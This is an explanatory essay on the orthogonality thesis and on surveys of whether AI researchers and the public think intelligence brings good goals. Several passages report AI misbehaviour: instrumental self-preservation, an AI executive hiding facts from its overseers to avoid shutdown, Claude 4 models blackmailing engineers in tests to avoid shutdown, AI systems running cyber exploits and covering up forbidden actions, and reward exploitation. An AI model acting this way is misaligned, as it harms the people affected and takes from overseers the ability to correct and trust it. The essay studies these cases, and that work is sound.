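# Does technical knowledge predict the belief that AI capability and AI goals come apart?

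## What does it mean for capability and goals to come apart?

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis in 2012, and many writers who warn that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could endanger humanity rely on it. Other people expect that a machine much cleverer than any human would also be wiser and kinder, or at least too sensible to do anything monstrous.

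The claim that "capability and goals come apart" can mean several things, and a person may accept it in one sense and reject it in another. This is partly why it is hard to test whether people who know how AI systems work agree with Bostrom more often than people who don't.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, imagines a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. He argues that almost every point on the graph represents an agent that could exist. He uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve goals, not good judgment about which goals are worth having. Much of the later dispute depends on this definition.

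The usual example is a machine whose only final goal is to make paperclips. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives a simple reason to think such a machine possible. If aliens offered you a million dollars for every paperclip you made, you would have no special trouble estimating how many paperclips each plan would produce and choosing the plan with the most. A machine could run the same search without being paid, because the number of paperclips is the score by which it ranks plans. The same method would work if the score were lives saved, and getting better at the search would not change what the score measures.

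Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the thesis. Armstrong says the thesis is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence (an agent that wants to be much less efficient will soon become less intelligent), and others are so complicated that they would cripple any agent that had them. Armstrong excludes these goals and defends the remaining claim: "High-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals".

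One of Armstrong's arguments uses an Oracle, a hypothetical superintelligence that gives accurate answers to questions about the world. If the Oracle were connected to a machine of ordinary human ability whose goal was to make paperclips, the machine could use the Oracle to predict the results of each available action, then take the one that led to the most paperclips. Together they would amount to a superintelligence with paperclips as its goal. Anyone who denies the thesis therefore has to say that nobody could build the Oracle, which is hard to defend because every superintelligence must be able to foresee consequences. Armstrong also considers the idea that all superintelligences would converge on a few goals. For that to be true, convergence would have to happen even when builders who wanted a different goal foresaw it and tried to prevent it.

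Bostrom pairs the orthogonality thesis with the instrumental convergence thesis, which explains why a strange goal might be dangerous. It claims that agents with very different final goals would seek similar means, such as resources and self-preservation. A machine that makes paperclips and a machine that calculates digits of pi will both do better if they keep running, keep their goals, and have more computing power and raw material. Neither needs to value survival for its own sake or to dislike anyone. Bostrom imagines the pi machine cooperating with people for as long as that yields more digits, then destroying them once it expects their destruction to yield more. Bostrom also limits the claim, since an agent may lose more than it gains by expanding if it has no easy way to gather resources or if it competes with others of similar power.

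### Four claims that surveys blur

At least four separate claims tend to travel together in discussions of this subject:

- (a) Possibility: a highly intelligent AI with bad or alien goals could exist.
- (b) Divergence: raising an AI's intelligence does not by itself improve its goals.
- (c) Misalignment by default: advanced AI, trained as developers actually train it, will not share human values unless someone makes a special effort.
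- (d) Catastrophe: the result would be disastrous for humanity.

The divergence belief is the belief that (b) is true. People who deny (c) expect alignment by default. A risk belief is a view about how likely or how serious a catastrophe is, as in (d).

Misalignment can be possible without being the default. An engineer could design a bridge that falls down on its first day, but we can't infer much from that about the bridges engineers build. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis is about which combinations of capability and goals are logically possible, and that it leaves open how easy it would be to give a superintelligence any particular goal. Arbital also points out that the possible designs include kind AIs as well as paperclip makers. So a person can accept (a) and still reject (c) if they believe that nearly all developers want an AI with decent values and that such values are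 no harder to instil than others.

Someone who holds the divergence belief can share the same optimism, because they may think that training on human writing and human feedback contributes a lot to good values even though intelligence contributes nothing. Someone could also accept (a) and deny (b) by holding that intelligence usually improves an agent's goals but that exceptions are possible.

(c) does not entail (d) either. (c) includes the phrase "unless someone makes a special effort", and that effort might succeed. An AI with the wrong values might also be too weak to do much damage, or its operators might notice and shut it down. The usual argument from bad goals to disaster relies on instrumental convergence, so someone who doubts instrumental convergence can accept (c) and remain fairly calm. (d) also does not entail (c). A person may put a high probability on catastrophe because they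 expect a dictator or a terrorist group to misuse a perfectly obedient AI, and may never have thought about whether intelligence improves goals.

To use invented figures, a respondent could consistently assign a probability of 99% to (a), 30% to (c) and 3% to a catastrophe caused by an AI's own goals. The only requirement is that (c) be no more probable than (a), since whatever will happen must be possible.

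The phrase "by default" is also ambiguous. Companies already give their chatbots alignment training, which is intended to make them behave well. A respondent who regards this training as an ordinary part of building an AI may say that AI will share human values by default. Another respondent with the same expectations may count it as special effort and say the opposite. Unless the survey specifies whether alignment training is part of the default, it will record a disagreement where none exists.

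### Arguments that intelligence brings good values

The philosopher Peter Railton suggested in 2020 that learning to respond properly to evidence and learning to respond properly to moral considerations may have a common basis. If so, a system that developed high general intelligence would also develop moral sensitivity, which would be hard to remove without damaging its other abilities. Railton cites research on psychopaths, whose moral failings accompany certain cognitive deficits. His suggestion is compatible with (a), because he does not claim that every route to superintelligence produces a moral agent. It counts against (b) and, if the effect is strong enough, against (c).

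Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon make a related argument about the meaning of "intelligence". Humans can ask whether their goals are sensible, so a machine that surpassed humans at every kind of thinking should be able to do the same. It should then recognize that making paperclips is not worth sacrificing a planet.

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung answers both arguments by separating moral competence (understanding moral norms) from moral motivation (caring about acting on them). A superintelligence might write superb ethics papers and correctly say what it ought to do whenever someone asked, yet have no inclination to do it. If its only final goal is to make paperclips, it has no reason to change that goal, because doing so would normally mean fewer paperclips. People do revise their goals, but Dung replies that we do not revise our most basic drives, such as those for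 food and oxygen, and that AI training may fix a system's goals through a process separate from its reasoning.

This is persuasive for a machine that already has a settled goal, but less decisive against Railton, whose suggestion concerns the earlier stage when a system acquires goals while learning everything else. Dung's evidence on that stage comes from reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system by rewarding some outcomes. Developers can choose almost any reward and get a system that excels at collecting it. Some game-playing systems have learned to circle indefinitely, gathering points instead of playing the game as intended. But Dung leaves open whether the ability to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks could also develop from training on almost any reward. If it could not, broad competence would put some limits on a system's goals, which is roughly what Railton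 has in mind.

A different argument, set out by Olle Häggström in 2018, comes from metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and how anyone could know them. It has three premises: there are objective moral truths (moral realism), these truths are knowable, and anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is thereby motivated to do it (moral internalism). If all three are true, a superintelligence would presumably know what is right and therefore have some motive to do it.

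Both premises have serious support. Dung quotes a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which 65% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. At most about 41% could therefore hold both views, and Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. Many internalists also hold a weaker version, in which moral judgment motivates only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither.

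Dung's main reply is that strong internalism wouldn't help even if it were true, because it is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment. A strong internalist can accept that a professor of moral philosophy could lecture brilliantly on duty and feel no pull to do any of it, but would say that the professor isn't making genuine moral judgments. The strong internalist would say the same of a machine that announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, which Dung calls "not comforting".

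An opponent could answer that a mind incapable of genuine moral judgment must be defective in other ways too, and hence less capable. That would be a real objection to the strong form of the thesis in Arbital's entry. The weak form is that, for any achievable goal, some possible agent has that goal. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to anything. If paperclip makers had to be a little stupid to keep wanting paperclips, the strong form would be false. Part of the dispute is therefore empirical, because it depends on whether bad goals make an agent less capable. Clear evidence that they don't would still leave (c) undecided. So would a proof of moral realism, since an AI that discovered the moral truth might find that it differs from what humans value.

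### The complaint that the thesis predicts nothing

Some critics accept the orthogonality thesis but object that people draw far too much from it. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay from the effective altruism community, separates three claims that defenders of the thesis conflate. The first is that an unfriendly superintelligence is theoretically possible. The second is that there is a substantial chance of getting one. The third and strongest is that intelligence and motivation are almost unrelated, so an AI's goals are like a random draw from an enormous space and will almost certainly be incompatible with human life. According to the essay, Bostrom and Armstrong argue for the first claim but use language that encourages readers to believe the other two.

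The essay also reports two informal polls. In one, 14 of 16 respondents said that the orthogonality thesis implies no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. In the other, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose options about theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny, and an early comment on the second poll may have steered the answers. Still, even people who recognised the term seem to have disagreed about what it meant, so a survey question asking whether someone "agrees with the orthogonality thesis" could measure quite different beliefs.

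The complaint is right on its central point, that nobody can get from "could exist" to "will probably exist" without evidence about how developers build AI. Armstrong makes the same point when he writes that, for AI designers, the relevance of the thesis is "mainly limited to a warning" that intelligence alone won't guarantee good goals. Bostrom goes further in places. He says, for example, that it is probably technically easier to build a superintelligence that values only digits of pi than one that values human welfare. But this is a prediction about engineering, and the thesis is not evidence for it. If the thesis is true, though, nobody can declare an AI safe merely because it is intelligent.

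### What AI systems show as of 2026

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now provide some evidence about (b) and (c), which at first sight favours the optimists. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The dilemmas were modelled on the Moral Machine, an experiment that collected 40 million such decisions from people around the world. Takemoto estimated how strongly nine factors, including age, species and lawful crossing, influenced each model's choices, then measured how far that pattern was from the human average. Larger models tended to be closer to the human average. The correlation between the ranking by size and the ranking by distance was -0.73, where -1 would mean that every larger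 model was closer than every smaller one. Ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) reduced the distance by only about 21%.

Two other studies found similar results, with complications. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) compared models with lay people on questions about harming some people to help others and about caring for everyone impartially. Most models differed markedly from the human sample, rejecting harm and endorsing impartial concern more strongly, but the larger models were closer to it. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024) also found that larger open models were closer to human judgments. But size can't explain all the differences it found. Of two successive versions of a model, both with 8 billion parameters, the newer was twice as far from the human pattern as the older (1.6 against 0.8).

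In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) argue that more capable models generally show better values because companies spend heavily on teaching them to behave well. A capable model without that training, they argue, does not show the same moral alignment. A correlation between capability and good values in today's products is therefore compatible with the belief that capability and goals can diverge, because the people who build the most capable models also work on their values.

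Takemoto's data neither confirm nor refute this. If better alignment methods were driving the trend, we might expect newer models to do better than older ones of the same size, but Takemoto found no such effect. However, 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, which leaves little time for methods to improve. The study also favoured instruction-trained models, because models without that training often gave unreliable answers. A cleaner test would compare large and small models that have had no alignment training.

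All these studies measure judgment, which is closer to moral competence than to moral motivation. Evidence about conduct is less reassuring. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, which makes Claude, tried to correct a failure in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 was more prone to such behaviour than the less powerful Claude Sonnet 4. This is the opposite of what one would expect if capability brought good values, although a comparison of two models proves little.

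Training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining temptations much like those in the tests cut misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate dropped to about 3%. But training on cases resembling the tests reduced misbehaviour on those tests and not on separate audits. A far smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked as well as the best test-like training and gave better results on a broader audit of behaviour. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) also helped. Combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, these documents cut the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%.

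In these experiments, the underlying model stayed the same while its conduct changed with its training. That fits Myers and Everett's account, though capability may still contribute. The experiments also suggest that good conduct in one setting is weak evidence of good conduct in another. Kutasov and colleagues trace the original failure to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat and did not carry over when the model had to act through software tools. In December 2026, Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that safety work increasingly needs interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, partly to anticipate how training will shape its alignment. Lindsey also reported that Claude and other AI systems had directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and had tried to cover up forbidden actions.

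People who know this evidence well can hold mixed views. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, originally written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) judges most current models to be "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. In a survey about only today's systems, evhub would count as an optimist.

### Where survey questions fall

Few surveys ask about (b) or (c) directly. The table lists common types of survey question, paraphrased, with the claim each comes closest to measuring.

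| Type of question | Nearest claim | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Could a superintelligent AI have goals that harm people? | (a) Possibility | Whether anyone is likely to build one |
| How moral is this AI, now that it has become more intelligent? (Myers and Everett used questions of this kind) | (b) Divergence | Whether the respondent credits intelligence itself or the training that came with it |
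| Will advanced AI share human values without special effort? | (c) Misalignment by default | What counts as special effort, and how bad failure would be |
| Does Stuart Russell's argument about badly specified objectives raise an important problem? | (c), mixed with a judgment of importance | Whether the respondent expects developers to solve it |
| How likely is AI to cause human extinction? | (d) Catastrophe | Whether the danger lies in the AI's goals or in human misuse |
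| How worried are you about AI? | None in particular | Whether the worry concerns jobs, privacy, misuse or the AI's goals |

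## What do machine-learning researchers believe?

If technical knowledge led people to the divergence belief, the belief should be common among those who build AI systems. But none of the main surveys of machine-learning researchers includes a direct question about whether greater intelligence would improve an AI's goals, which is claim (b). The nearest questions are about claim (c), that advanced AI will not share human values without special effort, and they mix it with judgments about danger or importance. The most quoted figures are about catastrophe, claim (d), and provide the least information about goals.

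### Two arguments put to 97 researchers

In February and March 2022 the researcher Vael Gates interviewed 97 people who worked on machine learning. Gates chose 92 of them from people who submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the field's largest conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. Most were young men at universities, and 38 were PhD students.

Gates introduced the first argument with a story about an AI chief executive whose owners tell it to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Engineers find it hard to turn such wishes into a mathematical goal, and may still find it hard when AI is far more capable. Gates then asked what the interviewee thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous.

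The second argument continued the story of the AI executive, which notices that some of its plans fail because people shut it down. It has to submit a one-page memo for human approval, so it leaves out whatever might alarm the reader. Nobody has given it a survival instinct, but staying switched on helps it do its job. This is an example of instrumental convergence. Gates asked whether highly intelligent systems would have an incentive to stay switched on, and whether that would be dangerous.

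Of the 95 people who gave a view on the first argument, 55 (58%) called it valid at some point, and 55 of the 91 who gave a view on the second (60%) said the same of that one. Among the 68 interviewees from universities who responded to both arguments, 44% accepted both.

These figures overstate acceptance, because Gates's team counted anyone who ever called an argument valid, even if the same person also rejected it. Fifty-eight people called the first argument invalid at some point, so at least 18 said both in one conversation. Many of them were probably working out what they thought as they spoke. Only 41% of the group had heard of AI alignment before. The group seems to have been split, with a slight lean towards acceptance.

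The commonest objections to the first argument are more informative than the totals:

- Researchers will solve the problem in the normal course of developing AI.
- Humans have alignment problems too, which puts some limit on how much worse AI could make things.
- Developers will test systems and add safeguards before releasing them.
- Designers will not write objectives that cause the problem.
- Alignment does not have to be perfect.

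People raised similar objections to the second argument. They said designers would avoid objectives that led an AI to resist shutdown, or that humans and other AI systems would monitor it.

None of these objections is that a cleverer machine would be kinder. Someone who expects testing to catch bad behaviour assumes that bad behaviour is possible. Someone who relies on designers to write good objectives thinks that the objective, not the machine's intelligence, determines what it pursues. So most of these objectors could accept (b), and some could also accept (c) if they count testing and careful design as special effort. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the first category was mixed and may include a few people who did expect good values to come with intelligence. Still, if Railton's or Müller and Cannon's view were popular among these researchers, it would probably be listed separately.

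The share of researchers who never called the first argument valid also varied by specialism. It was 58% in natural language processing (which deals with text and speech), 57% in computer vision, 30% in reinforcement learning (where researchers choose rewards and often see systems exploit them), and 18% among those working on present-day safety, privacy, fairness and related subjects. Each group had fewer than 20 people. Those who accepted both arguments also tended to have more influential publications and to work at higher-ranked universities (a correlation of -0.37 with rank, where 1 is the best). This hints that researchers with higher standing in the field are more likely to accept the arguments, but Gates's team calculated many correlations and warned against treating any of them as statistically significant. A university's rank is also a poor measure of how much someone knows about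 training AI.

The interviews have other weaknesses. One person sorted most of the answers, and nobody else systematically checked the sorting. Gates sometimes chose questions based on how interested the interviewee seemed. The interviews also took place before ChatGPT's release, and Gates's example of an impressive system was GPT-3.

### Russell's argument, and how much it matters

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked a much larger group about a related argument. In October 2023 they wrote to researchers who had published the year before at any of six leading AI conferences and journals. They offered $50 and described the subject only as the future of AI progress, so that the invitation would be less likely to attract people with strong views about risk. They received 2,778 responses, a 15% response rate. Each respondent saw a random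 selection of the questions, so most results are based on far fewer answers.

One set of survey questions began with a summary of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns that a very capable system will deliver "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". For example, a system told to shorten a hospital's waiting list might remove patients from it. Of the respondents, 41% called this a very important problem and another 13% placed it among the most important in the field. The other 46% chose "moderately important", "not important" or "not a real problem".

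This is close to (c), but a rating of importance doesn't show what a respondent believes will happen. Someone who thinks the failure is unlikely might still rate it very important because it would be so bad, and someone who is sure it will happen in some form might rate it less important because they expect it to be a nuisance.

The answers bear on (b) indirectly. It would be odd to call Russell's problem very important if you thought that any sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what its makers wanted and then do it. Most people who chose the top two answers presumably don't think that. But they may never have considered the matter in those terms, and the survey had no question that required them to.

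About 36% of respondents called the problem harder than other problems in AI, and 21% called it much harder. Yet they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems. A researcher can consistently hold both views. They may believe that the problem will matter a great deal in 20 years but that nobody can do much about it until the relevant systems exist, or they may think it is too hard to be a good use of time. So low enthusiasm for alignment research is weak evidence that researchers expect AI to be aligned by default.

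Compared with a similar survey in 2016, respondents rated the problem as more important, more difficult and more valuable to work on. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023. People can support safety research because of many worries besides an AI's goals, and Grace and colleagues' examples of such research included policy work and making algorithms easier to interpret.

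### Goals among other worries

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues also asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits in 2043. For ten of the traits, the median answer (the middle one when all the answers are put in order) was an even chance or better. The exception was "take actions to attain power". About 60% of Gates's interviewees had been willing to call the instrumental argument valid, so some researchers may accept that a highly intelligent system would have a reason to seek power and still doubt that real systems will act on it within 20 years. Because the wording was "at least some", one power-seeking system would be enough, which puts the question nearer to (a), possibility, than to (c).

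In the other part, 1,345 respondents rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. One scenario was that a powerful AI "has its goals not set right, causing a catastrophe". It ranked seventh by the share of respondents who thought it deserved extreme concern. False information, including deepfakes, ranked first, and 86% thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Each of the other scenarios got one of those two ratings from more than 30% of respondents. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the answers don't show whether respondents rated a scenario highly because they thought it likely or because they thought it disastrous.

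A third result seems to point the other way. Of 671 respondents asked how far people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research, 11% answered "almost entirely" and 44% "to a large extent". The total, 55%, is almost the same as the 54% who considered Russell's problem important.

Both results could be true if they come from opposite halves of the field, or if respondents had different concerns in mind. The question was about "people's concerns" in general, so a researcher could have been thinking of robots that turn evil, or of people who believe that a chatbot is conscious, while regarding Russell's argument as perfectly sound. Grace and colleagues suggest that the result may reflect a belief that the public misunderstands AI. It doesn't show whether researchers consider the divergence belief a misunderstanding, so citing the 55% as a rejection of that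 belief is a guess.

Results from the later wave, which Grace said in 2025 were on their way, are now out. The survey dates from 2024 and had 1,580 respondents, all of whom had published at leading AI venues. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, from AI Impacts, the research project Grace leads, sums up their view of advanced AI in its headline as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". "Unsafe" fits a belief in (c) and a fear of misuse equally well.

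### A 5% chance of extinction

The best-known figure from the 2023 survey measures (d). All respondents imagined that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median probability for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%, and the mean was 9%. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists, and 58% of all respondents, gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

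Each respondent also answered one of three more direct questions about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The medians were 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. For the most general wording, which 1,321 people answered, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%. A minority with very high estimates pulls the mean up, so a typical researcher is much less worried than the mean suggests.

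Most of these questions don't specify how AI would cause the disaster, so a respondent who answers 5% may fear only misuse. The closest of the three wordings to the divergence belief was about extinction caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI, although people could lose control of a system for reasons other than its goals.

Extinction through loss of control of AI is one kind of extinction through AI, so it cannot be more probable than extinction through AI in general. Yet 51% of respondents asked about loss of control gave at least a 10% chance, compared with 47% of those asked the general question. Different people answered the two questions, and the gap is small enough to be chance. But if researchers thought most of the danger came from misuse, the answers about loss of control should have been clearly lower. Perhaps they see loss of control as the main route to extinction,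 or perhaps many people asked for a probability of extinction enter a small round number, whatever cause the question specifies.

The second explanation has some support. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates estimated the size of existential risks from AI. The estimates were lower by a factor of close to a million when the experimenters gave the odds of some other rare events as examples. Machine-learning researchers are more used to numbers, so their estimates may be steadier. Even so, I would put little weight on the difference between 5% and 10%, or perhaps between 5% and 1%.

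### One greatest worry

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking researchers for probabilities at all. They think this treats people who know how to do AI research as if they also had special knowledge of the future, and hides how varied and uncertain researchers' opinions are. Grace had already argued, in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, that people underrate its methods because they misunderstand them.

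O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) ran a survey in June and July 2024. They invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to a large online archive and analysed 4,260 responses, with a response rate of 7.6%. Their sample was broader than that of Grace and colleagues because it included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. In one open-ended question, they asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

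The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%. One respondent who worried about bad actors added, "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself".

The 3.4% is compatible with a median extinction estimate of 5%, because O'Donovan and colleagues asked for a top priority, while Grace and colleagues asked for a probability. Suppose a researcher thinks AI has a 5% chance of eventually destroying humanity and a 95% chance of flooding the next election with lies. Asked for one worry, the researcher may well write "misinformation", which is nearer and almost certain. That researcher would not be counted in the 3.4%, but would be exactly at the median of the other survey. In principle, every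 researcher could give extinction a 5% chance without any of them naming it as their greatest worry.

A person who fully believed there was a 5% chance of extinction would probably worry about it more than anything else. The small share of researchers who mentioned extinction therefore suggests that many of them hold such estimates lightly, or would not have produced one without a prompt. The open-ended question, however, records what comes to mind first, so it misses beliefs that people hold but seldom think about.

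A separate category, "Alignment and control", is more relevant to the divergence belief. It accounted for 4.0% of answers, including one from a researcher who feared high-stakes decisions by AI "without knowing that is aligned with our interests". In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam writes that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story" because of this category. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, still concludes that such fears are a small part of researchers' concerns. Together the two categories cover 7.4% of answers, or less if some answers fell into both.

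O'Donovan and colleagues infer from their survey that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence, but their data only partly support this. 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. The team did not define AGI, which roughly means AI that can match humans in all areas. Among those who thought AGI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not.

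Gates had similarly found that interviewees who thought AGI would never arrive were less likely to accept the argument about designers' intentions. Some of the apparent disagreement about AI's goals may therefore be disagreement about whether very capable AI is coming. Someone who thinks it isn't has little reason to worry about its goals, and could readily accept (b) as a hypothetical claim.

### Older and newer surveys

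*AI hopes and fears in numbers* (Grace, 2017) reports on a 2016 survey in which 355 machine-learning researchers assigned probabilities to a range of good and bad outcomes. The median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 5%, the same as in the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of 524 researchers, who placed less importance on value alignment than the American public did. If technical knowledge made people more concerned about AI's goals, we would expect the opposite. But the survey is a poor test of this because it defined alignment too broadly, as AI that is "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values".

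In 2022, Julian Michael and others surveyed 327 researchers in natural language processing. About 36% agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. This question again measures (d), and two people who both give such a catastrophe a 5% chance might disagree about whether it is "plausible".

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study in late 2025 in which 272 AI experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. The bar for a catastrophe was much lower than extinction: it included financial losses of more than $100 billion, which a single bad hurricane can cause. With practical precautions in place, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks,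 environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. Judging by their names, these risks are more about AI's capabilities and who controls it than about its goals.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 that more than half of AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. In 2023, 35% of respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The two questions differ too much to prove that researchers changed their minds. Neither measures belief in any of claims (a) to (d), since a researcher might want slower development because of concerns about jobs, cyberattacks or an arms race.

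### How common is the divergence belief?

Slightly more than half of Gates's interviewees accepted the argument about designers' intentions, and slightly more than half of the respondents in 2023 considered Russell's problem important. Both arguments assume that intelligence alone will not correct a bad objective. Many who rejected Gates's version did so because they trusted engineers, which is also compatible with (b). So, as a rough guess, the share of machine-learning researchers who hold the divergence belief is probably higher than either figure and may be a large majority.

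There is reason to interpret these responses carefully, because people tend to agree with arguments that an interviewer or questionnaire presents, and both arguments contain the word "exactly", which makes them easier to accept. It is hard to deny that a complicated machine will differ in some way from what its designers intended, but a respondent can agree with that and still expect the differences to shrink as systems become more intelligent.

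We can say much less about alignment by default, because no survey here specified whether ordinary testing and training count as special effort. The share of researchers who accept (c) could be well below or well above half, depending on whether they count.

A better survey would separate capability from training. Researchers could compare two AI systems with the same alignment training, one far more capable than the other, and say whether they expect the more capable one's values to be closer to human values, further from them, or neither. They could then answer the same question about two systems with no alignment training. The first question would show whether they think capability helps training work, and the second whether they think it can replace training.

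Even a clear majority on both questions would not show that technical knowledge predicts the belief. Nearly everyone in these surveys has a lot of technical knowledge, so showing that would also require evidence that the belief is rarer among people who have less.

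## What do the public and policymakers expect?

Most polls about AI measure how worried people are, so they reveal little about whether the public holds the divergence belief. Myers and Everett came much closer to testing belief in claim (b), that raising an AI's intelligence does not by itself improve its goals. They told people how intelligent an AI was and asked how moral they expected it to be.

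### Nine experiments

Myers and Everett ran nine studies on UK residents recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They preregistered their hypotheses and main analyses before collecting data. They report 3,895 participants in total, but the samples they list add up to 3,913. Everett (2026), in *Experimental Studies on Perceptions of AI Intelligence and Morality, 2022-2025*, dates the data to 2023, so if participants had a real system in mind, it was probably an early version of ChatGPT.

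Four studies compared separate groups of people. In Study 1a, for example, participants read that experts had tested a hypothetical AI called OmegaAI and found its intelligence either extremely high or very low. Others read the same about a man called Tom. In Pilot A, one group read a forecast that AI would probably overtake human intelligence, and the other read that it would not come close in the near future. Participants then judged how far AI would support the ethical values that humans agree are important. Pilot B described OmegaAI succeeding or failing at vaccine research. This design was flawed because the more intelligent AI had also done something good, so the later studies described intelligence in general terms.

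In four other studies, participants read about OmegaAI and rated it, then learned that a breakthrough in machine learning had rapidly made it superintelligent and rated it again. In two of these studies, some participants instead read about Tom, who took a pill with the same effect. People who answer the same question again after reading about such a dramatic change may guess that the researchers want a different answer. The comparisons between separate groups don't have this problem, and it is reassuring that they gave the same result for morality.

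In Study 3, the most direct test of this question, participants used sliders to show how much they thought the breakthrough would reduce or increase each of the AI's traits.

The table gives the average ratings of the AI on a scale from 1 to 7, with the less intelligent version first. Study 3 used a scale from -50 (drastically reduced) to 50 (drastically increased).

| Study | What participants read about the AI | Morality | Trustworthiness | Danger |
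|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot A | Experts doubt or expect superhuman AI | 2.57, 3.20 | 3.26, 3.80 | 4.05, 5.08 |
| Pilot B | It fails or succeeds at vaccine research | 2.72, 3.65 | 3.10, 4.63 | 4.39, 4.07 |
| Pilot C | An AI like ChatGPT becomes superintelligent | 3.22, 3.46 | 3.82, 3.64 | 4.06, 4.89 |
| Pilot D | A basic autonomous AI becomes superintelligent | 2.68, 3.12 | 2.96, 3.37 | 3.92, 4.81 |
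| Study 1a | Its intelligence is very low or extremely high | 2.55, 3.49 | 2.70, 4.29 | 4.38, 4.39 |
| Study 1b | A very unintelligent AI becomes superintelligent | 2.43, 3.54 | 2.49, 4.29 | 4.49, 4.51 |
| Study 2a | As in 1a, with intelligence defined as achieving goals | 2.77, 4.03 (motivation) | 2.51, 4.48 | 4.60, 4.49 |
| Study 2b | As in 1b, with intelligence defined as achieving goals | 2.76, 4.51 (motivation) | 2.48, 4.52 | 4.68, 4.31 |
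| Study 3 | As in 2b, with direct ratings of change | +14.2 (motivation) | +18.1 | +12.8 |

In all nine studies, people expected a more intelligent AI to be more moral, so on average they did not hold the divergence belief.

### Knowing what is right and caring about it

Many people's everyday idea of intelligence includes good sense, so they might call an intelligent AI moral simply because they wouldn't call something foolish or cruel "intelligent". For Studies 2a, 2b and 3, Myers and Everett therefore used a definition close to Bostrom's, and told participants to think only of OmegaAI's ability to achieve whatever goal it was working towards.

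They also divided morality into competence and motivation, the distinction that Dung uses against Railton. For moral competence, participants rated how well OmegaAI would understand moral norms, predict whether its actions would turn out well or badly, and explain why they were right or wrong. For moral motivation, they rated how much it would care about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. Without this split, "OmegaAI would be more moral" might mean only that it would understand morality well, which hardly anyone in the debate over the orthogonality thesis would deny.

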